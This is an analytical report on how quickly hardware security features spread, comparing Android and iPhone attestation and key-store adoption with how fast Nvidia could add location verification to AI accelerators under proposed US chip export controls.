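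Some evidence suggests that Google's requirements influence manufacturers. Samsung shipped the Galaxy S6 without automatic encryption in 2015, when Google only recommended it, and Google's spokesman named the Galaxy S7 as a phone that had to have it in 2016. This change by one manufacturer is consistent with the prediction that adoptions cluster around deadlines, but a proper test would require the encryption dates of many more models.

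We can't use these features to test the prediction about relying parties, because encryption, pointer authentication and memory tagging protect a phone whether or not a bank checks for them. Each owner benefits from the first day, however few other phones have the feature. Attestation lacks this immediate benefit, so its rollout could be slower for reasons these comparisons would miss.

The choice of cases also favours Apple, because the sample includes only the three features that both ecosystems adopted and so leaves out any that Apple refused. GrapheneOS could respond to the Pixel 11 by turning its attention to Motorola, whose next phones will use Qualcomm chips with memory tagging. If Apple dropped memory tagging from an iPhone, its customers could not switch to another iPhone maker.

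## Measurements of phones in use and of the apps that rely on them

Most phones can now keep keys in secure hardware, but most apps don't use it. Google's rules and Apple's product range determined what new phones contained. Researchers have counted phone sales and searched the code of hundreds of thousands of apps to find out what hardware people's phones had and whether apps used it.

### Phones with a separate security processor

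A third of the smartphones sold in 2019 had some form of embedded hardware security, according to *One-Third of Global Smartphones Sold in 2019 Had Embedded Hardware Security* (2020), a press release from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Apple made 42% of them. Counterpoint does not define the term, but its examples are Apple's Secure Enclave, similar parts of Huawei's and Qualcomm's chips, the security chip in Google's Pixels, and a Samsung circuit that gives each chip a unique identity. It does not list trusted execution environments (TEEs). By 2019, Google had required secure hardware on nearly all new Android models for three years, so a count that included TEEs would have been far above a third. Counterpoint's figure is therefore closer to a count of phones with secure elements.

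The figure also gives a rough comparison of Apple with other manufacturers. If Counterpoint counted every iPhone, Apple made 42% of the third of smartphones that had security hardware, or 14% of all smartphones sold. Other manufacturers sold the remaining 86%, and their phones with security hardware were 19% of all sales, so about 22% of non-Apple phones had the hardware. Without Samsung's identity circuit, which is not a separate processor for keys, that share falls to 19%. Counterpoint Research's *35% of Smartphones Sold in H1 2020 Had Embedded Hardware Security* (2021) reports an overall share of 35% for the first half of 2020, with Apple making 39% of those phones. The same calculation gives about 25% for non-Apple phones.

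Counterpoint Research tracks sales by brand, model and chipset, not phones in use, but its forecasts allow a rough estimate. It expected 38% of all smartphones sold in 2021 to have embedded hardware security, and its *Over 50% Smartphones to Have Embedded Hardware Security by 2025* (2021) put the share at more than half by 2025. If Apple kept 14% of sales and the overall share rose steadily, the hardware would have been in roughly 25% of non-Apple phones sold in 2020, 28% in 2021, 31% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. If sales were also steady and phones lasted four years, about 30% of non-Apple phones in use at the end of 2023 would have had it.

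Hugenroth and colleagues estimated that 45% of Android devices had secure elements in 2023. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, first released in 2019 and later revised, reports more than three billion monthly active Android devices, so the two estimates differ by about 450 million devices. Either sales grew faster than Counterpoint forecast or the estimates cover different hardware. On both estimates, a bank that accepted only devices with secure elements in 2023 would have turned away more than half of Android devices but only about 4% of iPhones.

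### Bounding attestation coverage from Android versions

Most Android attestations come from the TEE, which Counterpoint appears to leave out. A bank that wants to know how many of its customers' phones can attest usually knows only which Android version each phone runs now, but Google's requirement depends on the version the phone launched with.

The bank can still put limits on the answer. Attestation arrived with Android 7.0, so coverage cannot exceed the share of phones on 7.0 or later. For the lower limit, suppose that no phone receives more than *k* major upgrades. A phone now running Android 8 + *k* must then have launched with 8.0 or later, when Google made attestation compulsory. So

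share running 8 + *k* or later ≤ coverage ≤ share running 7.0 or later

Suppose a bank finds that 95% of its customers' phones run Android 7.0 or later and 75% run Android 11 or later. If phones get at most three major upgrades, between 75% and 95% of them can attest. If they get at most two, the lower limit becomes the share on Android 10 or later, which might be 82%. The two limits get closer as people discard their oldest phones. The lower limit doesn't hold if manufacturers broke the rules or if owners installed newer versions themselves.

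Phones without Google's apps need a separate adjustment because their attestations do not lead to Google's root. If they made up a tenth of all Android phones and the 75% applied only to the rest, the lower limit for all Android phones would be about 68%. The adjustment matters less to a bank that distributes its app only through the Play Store, since few of its customers would have such phones.

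A phone that can attest may still fail a bank's check because Google has revoked its key or its owner has modified the software. Google can count these cases better than outsiders can, since phones with remote provisioning regularly request new certificates from its servers.

### How many apps keep keys in hardware

Researchers can search an app's code to find which of the phone's features it can call, without running the app. For KeyDroid, Blessing and colleagues unpacked free Play Store apps with at least 10,000 downloads, searched them for Android's hardware key store, and traced how the matching apps called it. They also used the forms in which developers tell Google what data their apps collect.

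| Group of apps | Apps | Share of group that refers to the hardware key store |
|---|---|---|
| All apps the researchers could unpack | 486,234 | 25% |
| Apps whose developers report collecting sensitive data | 159,241 | 44% |

The real shares are probably lower, because an app can contain code that it never runs or use the key store for something unimportant. About 95% of the calls that set up keys were in libraries, ready-made code that developers add to their apps. Some of these libraries were for analytics or app building, so a developer might not know that the app used secure hardware.

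Bove (2023) reached a similar result in *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features*, which covered 170,550 apps and excluded games and apps not updated since the start of 2020. According to Blessing and colleagues, 32% of the apps he studied contained a call to the key store, but Bove found that only 6.7% of apps called any TEE feature directly rather than through a library.

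One reason for the low use is that when a developer uses the standard Java encryption functions without naming a key store, Android keeps the key in software, even on a phone with a TEE or a secure element. Developers who want the secure element must request it separately, and Blessing and colleagues estimate that only 4.6% of all apps do so. Android's own library for encrypting files and settings accounts for nearly half of the StrongBox calls they found, so much of this use results from Google's choice rather than the developers'.

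Blessing and colleagues emailed 10,000 developers whose apps collected sensitive data but did not use the key store. Only 42 replied. Of these, 18 said their apps stored no credentials or did not need the protection, 14 cited compatibility or the age of their app, three mentioned speed, and two found the key store difficult to use. With so few replies, the proportions are unreliable. Compatibility is an expected concern in a fragmented ecosystem, but it is less of an obstacle than it seems because the key store falls back to software on phones without secure hardware.

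### Whether speed explains the low use

Blessing and colleagues measured how much slower secure hardware is than software, repeating most operations 100 times on each phone. On a Pixel 8, encrypting one mebibyte took 0.02 seconds in software, about 20 times as long in the TEE, and more than 700 times as long in the secure element. On the older Pixel 3, the secure element took 63 seconds for the same task.

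Banks rarely need to encrypt that much data with a hardware key. They can encrypt the data with a small software key and use the hardware to encrypt only that key. Encrypting 32 bytes, the size of such a key, took 0.007 seconds in the TEE and 0.013 in the secure element. The software key is in ordinary memory while the app uses it, so this method is somewhat less secure. Creating an RSA key pair, a common type for signatures, took 1.9 seconds in the TEE and 9.2 in the secure element. A bank would usually do this once per phone, so a customer might tolerate the delay.

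Speed is therefore a poor explanation for why apps avoid the TEE, but a better one for why they avoid the secure element. Among public software projects that turned the secure element off, the only specific reasons developers gave were slowness and unreliability. Developers of a Salesforce toolkit for building apps, for example, called the secure element too slow because they had to retrieve the key repeatedly.

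Google's guidance has also changed. In 2021 it formed an alliance with chip suppliers to make secure elements the "lowest common denominator" on Android. By February 2026, after Blessing and colleagues had published their results, its documentation described StrongBox as "not necessary" for most apps. Low use of secure elements may therefore be partly a sensible response to their drawbacks.

### How many apps ask for attestation

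In January 2021, more than four years after Android 7.0 introduced key attestation, almost no apps used it. For *SARA*, Imran, Farrukh and colleagues (2022) collected 112,886 apps with at least 1,000 installations from five Play Store categories, including finance and medical. Only five of the apps used key attestation, and none sent the result to a server. Some checked the certificates on the phone, which Google advises against, and others used them to show the owner the state of the device.

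Blessing and colleagues later found 2,724 calls that request attestation, or 0.98% of keys, and describe this as a significant increase. But Imran and colleagues counted apps, whereas Blessing and colleagues counted calls, so a library in 100 apps adds 100 to the total. The apps in the later study were also more popular and came from every category. At most 0.56% of them requested attestation, assuming each call was in a different app, compared with 0.004% in 2021. Use of attestation therefore probably rose, but it is unclear by how much.

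The 0.98% figure also understates how common attestation is among the keys that need it. About 92% of the keys were only for encryption and decryption, often of data that stays on the phone, where no outside party needs to check the key. Only 5.6% were for signing or authenticating messages. If all the attestation requests were for those keys, about one in six of them had an attestation. This is the most favourable estimate for Android, because attested keys can have other purposes.

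Many developers instead use Google's Play Integrity, a simpler service that gathers evidence about a phone and an app, including evidence from secure hardware where available. Google's servers then return a signed verdict that the developer's server can check. A search for key attestation calls misses apps that use Play Integrity, because Google's software collects the evidence. Play Integrity began to replace SafetyNet in 2022, and Google shut SafetyNet down in January 2025. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 for code from either service. An app can be in more than one category.

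| Category | Apps | Only SafetyNet | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| "Bank" in the app's technical name | 12,847 | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| US and other government apps | 814 | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Most of the bank apps with code of this kind referred only to SafetyNet, which no longer existed. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either did not depend on the result or carried on when the check failed. The category includes many small banks and misses large ones whose apps have other names, so the table does not show how many bank customers a working check protects.

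Libraries again inflate the apparent use of Play Integrity. More than half of the apps with Play Integrity code contained Firebase Authentication, a Google sign-in library. In about a third, the code was only in libraries, and one in seven never called the service.

Code searches can also miss apps that do check attestations, because developers of sensitive apps often scramble their code to hinder attackers. Steinböck, Troost and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested their search tool on 15 heavily protected apps that a security company had analysed by hand. The tool classified the apps' defences correctly only 39% of the time. The apps most likely to check attestations are therefore among the hardest to measure. A search also cannot show whether a bank's server rejects a bad attestation, records it or ignores it.

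Phone makers and app developers may also be waiting for each other. Since Android 9, a feature called Protected Confirmation has let an app ask the TEE to display a message, such as a payment order, and sign it once the owner presses a button. Google recommends but does not require that manufacturers support it. Imran and colleagues found no app that used it, and Blessing and colleagues found only two calls that turned it on. Payment apps seem to have an obvious use for it, but their developers would still need another method for phones without it.

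### Whether iPhone apps rely on the hardware sooner

Steinböck and colleagues provide the closest comparison between the two ecosystems. They examined 2,646 popular apps that exist on both Android and iOS, drawn from a list compiled in 2023. They searched each app's code, then ran the app for a minute on a modified phone.

| Service | Apps with the code | Apps seen using it |
|---|---|---|
| App Attest on iPhones | 4.1% | 1.1% |
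| Play Integrity on Android | 9.3% | None |
| SafetyNet on Android | 4.2% | One app |

In the code search, only 12 Android apps contained both Google services, so about 13% had at least one, three times the share of iOS apps with App Attest. MacDonald and Herwig found almost the same share, 13.3%, in their sample of popular apps. But when the researchers ran the apps, about 29 used App Attest and only one used a Google service. Neither comparison is conclusive, because code found in an app may never run, and a one-minute run is too short to reach checks that an app makes only at a payment or a sign-in. The researchers also dropped 676 apps that failed part of the analysis, and some of these may have failed because they had strong protection.

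These shares count every app equally, so they understate how many people have at least one app that relies on attestation. Suppose an iPhone owner has 40 apps picked at random from the popular ones. If 4.1% of popular apps use App Attest, there is an 81% chance that the owner has at least one that does. If 1.1% do, the chance is 36%.

By 2023 almost every iPhone had a secure element and App Attest had been available for three years, yet only about one in 25 popular iPhone apps contained App Attest. A shortage of suitable phones cannot explain this, though it might on Android. Apple's integration therefore brought the hardware to users sooner, but there is no clear evidence that other companies' apps used it sooner as a result.

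Integration may reduce the demand for attestation. An iPhone runs only apps signed by Apple unless its owner has broken its protections, so altered copies of an app are hard to spread. Altering and redistributing an app is easier on Android, so Android developers have more reason to check that their app is genuine. If only a small share of iPhone apps use App Attest, that could reflect less need as well as slower adoption.

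Developers can also be slow when no new hardware is involved. Google could shut down SafetyNet by itself, but replacing it in each app was up to the developer. MacDonald and Herwig compared successive versions of 814 government apps and found nine that had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, seven that had removed SafetyNet without a replacement, and 90 that still contained only SafetyNet three months after the shutdown. More than half of the government apps had not been updated in over two and a half years.

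## Who owns AI accelerators, and how fast a new Nvidia feature would reach them

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators, but other companies run nearly all of them. It controls the chip almost as fully as Apple controls the iPhone, but beyond the chip it relies on server makers and data-centre operators, much as Google relies on phone makers. Going by phones alone, a new Nvidia feature would spread more slowly than Apple's features and faster than Android's. But a feature that Nvidia put into every new chip could reach a majority of its computing power sooner than the Secure Enclave reached a majority of iPhones. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so most of it is very new.

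### What Nvidia controls

Confidential computing is a mode in which Nvidia's chips keep a customer's data and AI model hidden from the company that runs the server. It uses nearly every layer that Nvidia controls. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how it works on Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed the H100:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip. Software, firmware and the rest of the server never have access to it.
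2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on the rented server. The chip signs a report about itself, and the server's main processor adds measurements from its own TEE.
3. Nvidia's attestation service checks this evidence against the values that a genuine, unmodified system would produce.
4. If everything matches, the customer can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the AI model. The check usually happens only at startup, so it does not delay later requests.

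Nvidia both endorses the chip and verifies its evidence, the same two roles Apple has in App Attest. It also signs the chip's firmware and writes the driver. It could therefore add another signed statement to attestation, such as a report of how much work a chip has done, without waiting for another company's engineers. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern accelerators already track many of the quantities such a statement might report.

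Nvidia also controls NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators in the same server. The H100 had circuits to encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expected that encrypting NVLink would need additional hardware. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight chips. Since Nvidia makes the chips at both ends, it did not have to negotiate a format with other companies.

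The main processor is the exception, because the setup Nvidia describes relies on a TEE from Intel or AMD. A customer who wants assurance about the whole server therefore has to trust a second chip company. A simpler feature, such as a signed reply that proves which accelerator is answering, should not require a second company.

### What Nvidia leaves to others

Nvidia often sells its chips through server manufacturers and distributors, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips. Nvidia can still put a new feature into chips sold this way, but it may have no record of where they went. A location check needs that record, because a chip's position is suspicious only if its owner had said it would be somewhere else.

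After the sale, the operator decides when to install new firmware and whether to turn on a mode such as confidential computing. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance with confidential computing on, but in its own tests with one large language model, output per chip fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load and the length of the requests. The average loss was about 4%, which for a company with 100,000 such chips would equal the output of about 4,000 of them. Keeping the loss this low depends partly on changes to SGLang, a program for running language models that Nvidia does not develop alone. A location check should slow chips far less, because they would only have to answer an occasional message.

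The company that wants the protection often rents its accelerators rather than making or operating them. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer that rents can use confidential computing only if the cloud company offers it. A bank that wants attestation from phones it did not make is in a similar position, but a large AI developer can negotiate for confidential computing in its contract.

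Operators can also unintentionally prevent a feature from working. O'Gara and colleagues point out that many leading developers want to disconnect sensitive systems from the internet to prevent model theft. A disconnected chip cannot answer a location query from an outside server. Data centres also combine networking equipment and management software from several suppliers, so a limit on how many chips may work together would probably need changes from companies other than Nvidia.

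### Google, which runs its own chips

Google comes closer to Apple's position. It designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has run most of them in its own data centres. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company already tracks the location of its AI chips for security purposes. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Nvidia has publicly claimed that it cannot track its products after it sells them.

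Google's advantage here probably comes more from running the data centres than from designing the chips. According to the same two people, Google also tracks other AI chips in its data centres. A company that installs a chip, connects it to its network and controls the building has many ways to know where the chip is, whoever designed it. By the same reasoning, Microsoft or Amazon could track the Nvidia chips in their data centres without Nvidia's help.

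Tracking one's own chips is also much easier than proving their location to a regulator. Google needs to notice a theft or a misplaced server, whereas export controls need a check that works even when the chip's owner tries to cheat. Reuters does not describe Google's method, so it is unclear whether a dishonest owner could defeat it. Apple was in a similar position before it released App Attest.

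Google's integration is also weakening as it sells more TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reported that Google would begin selling TPU systems to outside customers, including Anthropic, which wanted at least a million TPUs. If those chips go into data centres that Google doesn't run, Google will depend on other operators, as Nvidia does.

### Who owns the computing power

Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the maximum number of simple 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second by the maximum for Nvidia's H100. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025, when chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The shares for other designers and other owners are the remainders.

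| Share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **By designer** | |
| Nvidia | 65% |
| Google (TPUs) | 18% |
| Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 17% |
| **By owner** | |
| Five largest US cloud companies | 71% |
| – of which Google | about 25% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 24% |

The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all major cloud companies except Meta. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share of computing power from Nvidia-designed chips appears to have fallen from 100% in early 2022, but part of that fall comes from better data, because Epoch AI has tracked TPUs only since 2023.

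This concentration is the main reason to expect a faster rollout than on Android. Google had to persuade dozens of phone makers and then wait for hundreds of millions of owners to replace their phones. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. If those five agreed to install an update, it would reach about half of Nvidia's computing power. The other half would be harder to reach because it belongs to many smaller cloud companies, AI developers and other organisations. Smugglers are also more likely to get chips from these lesser-known buyers than from large companies such as Microsoft.

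All these shares are estimates. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's reported revenue and estimates of its prices. It then divides the chips among customers using Nvidia's own statements, financial analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It is most confident in its totals for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives almost four million H100-equivalents for TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, or about 16% to 23% of a total of 20 million.

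Assumed prices are a weak point in the estimates, because a small change in them alters the estimated number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing an error in the Nvidia model pushed estimated H100 and H200 shipments apparently above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its assumed prices slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had started. Nvidia's disclosure helped keep the total realistic, but matching the disclosed number does not show that the assumed prices are right.

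Epoch AI does not count smuggled chips as Chinese-owned. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers and other sellers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, 100,000 chips would be only 0.5% of the 20 million. That is too few to change a calculation of coverage much, but these chips matter for export controls because a location check is meant to find them.

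### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

Suppose the world has *S* units of Nvidia computing power when Nvidia starts putting a feature into every new chip, and that this stock grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the total is *S* × *g*^*t*. If nobody retires a chip, the original *S* units still lack the feature, and the rest have it. So

coverage = 1 − *g*^(−*t*)

Epoch AI offers several estimates of *g*. The total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. For Nvidia's chips alone, growth was about 2.3 times a year from 2019 to 2024. Most recently, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate.

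The table includes a pessimistic case in which sales grow 2.5 times in 2026 and then stop growing. About 13 million H100-equivalents went on the market in 2025, so sales in 2026 would be about 33 million and the stock at the end of the year about 53 million. From the start of 2027, 33 million H100-equivalents with the feature would ship each year. The last row shows the phone market used in earlier estimates, where sales are steady and phones last four years.

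| Coverage if every new device has the feature | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, stock triples every year | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| AI chips, stock grows 2.5 times a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| AI chips, stock grows 2.3 times a year | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| AI chips, sales flat from 2027 | 38% | 56% | 65% |
| Phones, steady sales | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Half of Nvidia's computing power would have the feature after 8 to 10 months at the three growth rates, compared with two years for phones. Most of this difference comes from faster growth. Nvidia's control over its chips lets it add the feature to all new chips at once, but Android would have had the same adoption curve if every maker had added a feature to all its new phones on the same day and the phone market had been tripling each year.

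For the two previous generations of Nvidia chips, the formula somewhat overestimates the new generation's share of Nvidia's computing power after one year but is close by the second. With growth of 2.3 times a year, it gives 57% after one year and 81% after two. Ampere, the generation of the A100, provided 4% in the second quarter of 2020, 49% a year later and 79% a year after that. Hopper, the generation of the H100, went from 3% at the start of 2023 to 49% a year later and 77% by the end of 2024.

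The slow start is mostly because Nvidia keeps selling the old generation while it increases production of the new one. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that in the third quarter of 2022, when the H100 first went on sale, Nvidia sold only about 6,000 of them, alongside about 215,000 A100s. A feature that arrives with a new generation would follow this slower curve, while one that Nvidia added to every chip in production on the same day would spread as the formula predicts. Hopper also brought the H100's encryption circuits, so its rise is a fair guide to how fast a security component inside an Nvidia chip has spread.

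Installation adds more delay. By the end of 2025 chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one. If the stock triples every year, then after the first year a one-quarter delay reduces the share of running chips with the feature from 67% to 56%, and a two-quarter delay reduces it to 42%. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

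The result also depends on what one counts. Coverage rises more slowly when measured by number of chips than by computing power, because new chips are more powerful than old ones. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled. Coverage would rise faster than the table shows for some uses, such as running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for basic computing power. At that rate, 78% of that capacity would have the feature after one year and 95% after two.

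### What could slow the spread

Growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, it has already fallen from roughly six times a year in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Spending could also limit growth. Epoch AI expects companies to spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, and sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly after that. If sales stayed flat, coverage would still pass half in the second year but reach only 65% after three (see the flat-sales row of the table).

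A second difficulty is that old chips stay useful. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last around three years, but in Epoch AI's data, Ampere chips still had about 92% of their peak computing power at the end of 2024, more than four years after their release. The formula already assumes that nobody retires a chip, but even when coverage is high, a large amount of older computing power can lack a new feature. If Nvidia and every other designer had started shipping a feature at the end of 2025, the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold would still have lacked it. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at that time, so the older chips could have supplied almost 12 companies of its size. As coverage rose, these chips would become less important relative to the newest systems, but people could still use them.

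The third problem is competition. TPUs would not have a feature that Nvidia puts in every new chip it makes, so coverage of all AI computing power is the coverage of Nvidia's chips multiplied by Nvidia's share of new computing power. If that share stays at 65% and computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the feature would reach 39% of the world's AI computing power after one year, 55% after two and 61% after three, and could never exceed 65%.

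Nvidia's share of new computing power may already be lower. TPU shipments reached about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Total sales were about four million in the last quarter of 2025, and if they grew 2.5 times a year, they would have reached about eight million by the same quarter, giving TPUs a quarter of the total. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei together kept the 17% they held at the end of 2025, Nvidia would have 58%, and half of the world's computing power would have the feature after about 26 months instead of 19. If Nvidia's share fell to half or less, a majority of the world's computing power might never have it. These estimates are rough because they compare one company's shipments with a projected total.

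Other designers are also expanding. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the chief executive of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, saying that shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are increasing. More designers make the industry more like Android, but they do not all depend on one company's app store as Android phone makers do, so none of them can set the rules for the others.

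Chips from Nvidia's rivals matter for an international agreement that limits how much computing power anyone uses to train an AI model, because a developer could switch to TPUs or Huawei's chips. They matter less for finding smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18% or so went to other countries, and a location check aimed at smuggling would matter most for the Nvidia chips there.

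### The time before the first shipment

All these figures count from the day Nvidia starts shipping a feature. How long it takes to reach that day depends mainly on whether the feature needs new circuits. O'Gara and colleagues say that approaches requiring significant changes to the design of AI hardware "could require several years to progress to production". They consider methods that can be added to existing chips especially valuable, because companies keep buying chips without the feature while new designs are developed.

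Published estimates are shorter for methods that use what chips already have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers only methods that could be in place in about a year. One of them uses attestation hardware already in chips to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to trusted servers. According to Reuters, Bill Foster, a US congressman who once designed chips, also said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster considered it more complex to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

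One year is a judgement of what is feasible, and no company has delivered a feature like this one in that time. The year also covers work outside the chip, such as setting up the servers and deciding who may see the results. Existing hardware is a weaker basis than hardware designed for the purpose. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the security components in today's chips were designed for other threats. These components mostly protect the owner from outsiders, whereas a regulator needs them to withstand tampering by the owner.

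At the end of 2024, chips older than Hopper provided 23% of the computing power of Nvidia chips in use. If the total grew to between 2.3 and 3 times its 2024 level in 2025, and nearly all the new chips were Hopper or later, the older chips' share would have fallen to between 8% and 10%. About nine-tenths of the computing power could then receive an update that needs Hopper's security hardware, if operators install it.

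The table compares three ways of deploying a feature, assuming the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold each year. In the first, Nvidia issues an update after one year and includes it in all new chips. Its five largest customers, which own half of the existing chips, install the update immediately, and other owners never do. In the second, the feature goes only into new chips after one year. In the third, the feature needs new circuits and a lead time of three years, which is one reading of "several".

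| Years after the decision | Update, one-year lead | New chips only, one-year lead | New circuits, three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| 4 | 97% | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 84% |

These are shares of Nvidia's computing power, and they assume that operators leave the feature on. Choosing between an update and new circuits makes a bigger difference than choosing whether to update old chips. Cooperation from the smaller operators matters a lot in the first year or two but hardly at all by the fourth, when old chips that never received the update account for only 3% of the total.

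Rapid growth also makes delay more harmful. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and a feature misses one generation of chips, the computing power without it grows more than sixfold during the two-year wait for the next. In a market with steady sales, as with phones, the number of devices in use without a feature stays the same however late the feature arrives, and owners eventually replace them all.

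## Nvidia's record on adding controls to its chips

Nvidia's recent chips already contain signing keys, so an update that helps prove their location might take only about a year. That estimate assumes Nvidia wants to build the update, and its past behavior is the best evidence of whether it does. In 2021 it added a cryptocurrency mining limit to new consumer cards within months. In 2025 members of Congress proposed compulsory location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia argued against them and built an optional tool that could do part of the checking. A year and a half after the proposal, it made the tool compulsory for some customers.

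### The mining limit of 2021

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many of Nvidia's graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia designed a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and slowed them down without slowing games. It first appeared on a new card that winter, and within a few months most of Nvidia's new consumer cards had it. Nvidia did not add it to cards that people already owned.

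Nvidia could move this fast because it controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver. It also wanted the limit, because shortages annoyed gamers and the company had begun selling separate cards to miners. But miners could make more money by getting around the limit, and over the next year or so they largely succeeded.

Like Nvidia's mining limit, a location check on an AI chip would face owners who profit from defeating it. The comparison is imperfect because the limit had to recognise a pattern of work, which miners could disguise, whereas a location check can rely on a key that never leaves the chip.

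### The Chip Security Act in its original form

US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and smugglers evade the controls by buying through companies in other countries. On 8 May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make smuggling harder. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a version in the House a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

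The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering.

The bill would also have given Commerce a year to study additional controls, including ways to check what a chip was computing and ways to change how a smuggled chip functioned. Commerce would then have had to require any controls it judged appropriate within two more years. Proposals to limit AI training depend on checking what chips compute, so the bill could have led to controls that did much more than prevent smuggling.

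Supporters argued that the location check needed little new technology. In S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, who had worked on the House bill, described how data centres could prove they had a chip by using hardware already inside it to answer cryptographic challenges.

### Backdoors, and questions from China

Nvidia first said that the location requirement could not be met, according to former congressional staff. They told the news outlet Semafor that the company said in 2025 that meeting it would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool (reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security weaknesses. One former staffer said that a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.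 These accounts are second-hand and come from people who disagreed with Nvidia, but they match the company's public position at the time.

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, its chief security officer published a post arguing that backdoors and kill switches, which let somebody disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers.

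China's reaction gave Nvidia a commercial argument against the bill, since foreign buyers who suspect that an American agency can watch or disable Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy from someone else. But the reaction is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and so had another reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's.

The bill mainly required location checks, but the Senate text also called for Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips functioned, which would include switching them off. The worry about kill switches in Nvidia's August post was therefore a reasonable reading of the bill's second stage, but it was not an objection to the location checks in the first.

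### The optional tool

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets a data-centre operator monitor all its Nvidia chips in one dashboard. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can read data but cannot change how a chip works. Nvidia described the software as an optional tool for keeping machines running, and stated in the same post that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

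The software can also indicate where chips are. It groups machines by physical or cloud location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it also estimates a chip's position, partly from how long network messages take. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could stop smuggling. Nvidia planned for the tool to support Blackwell chips first.

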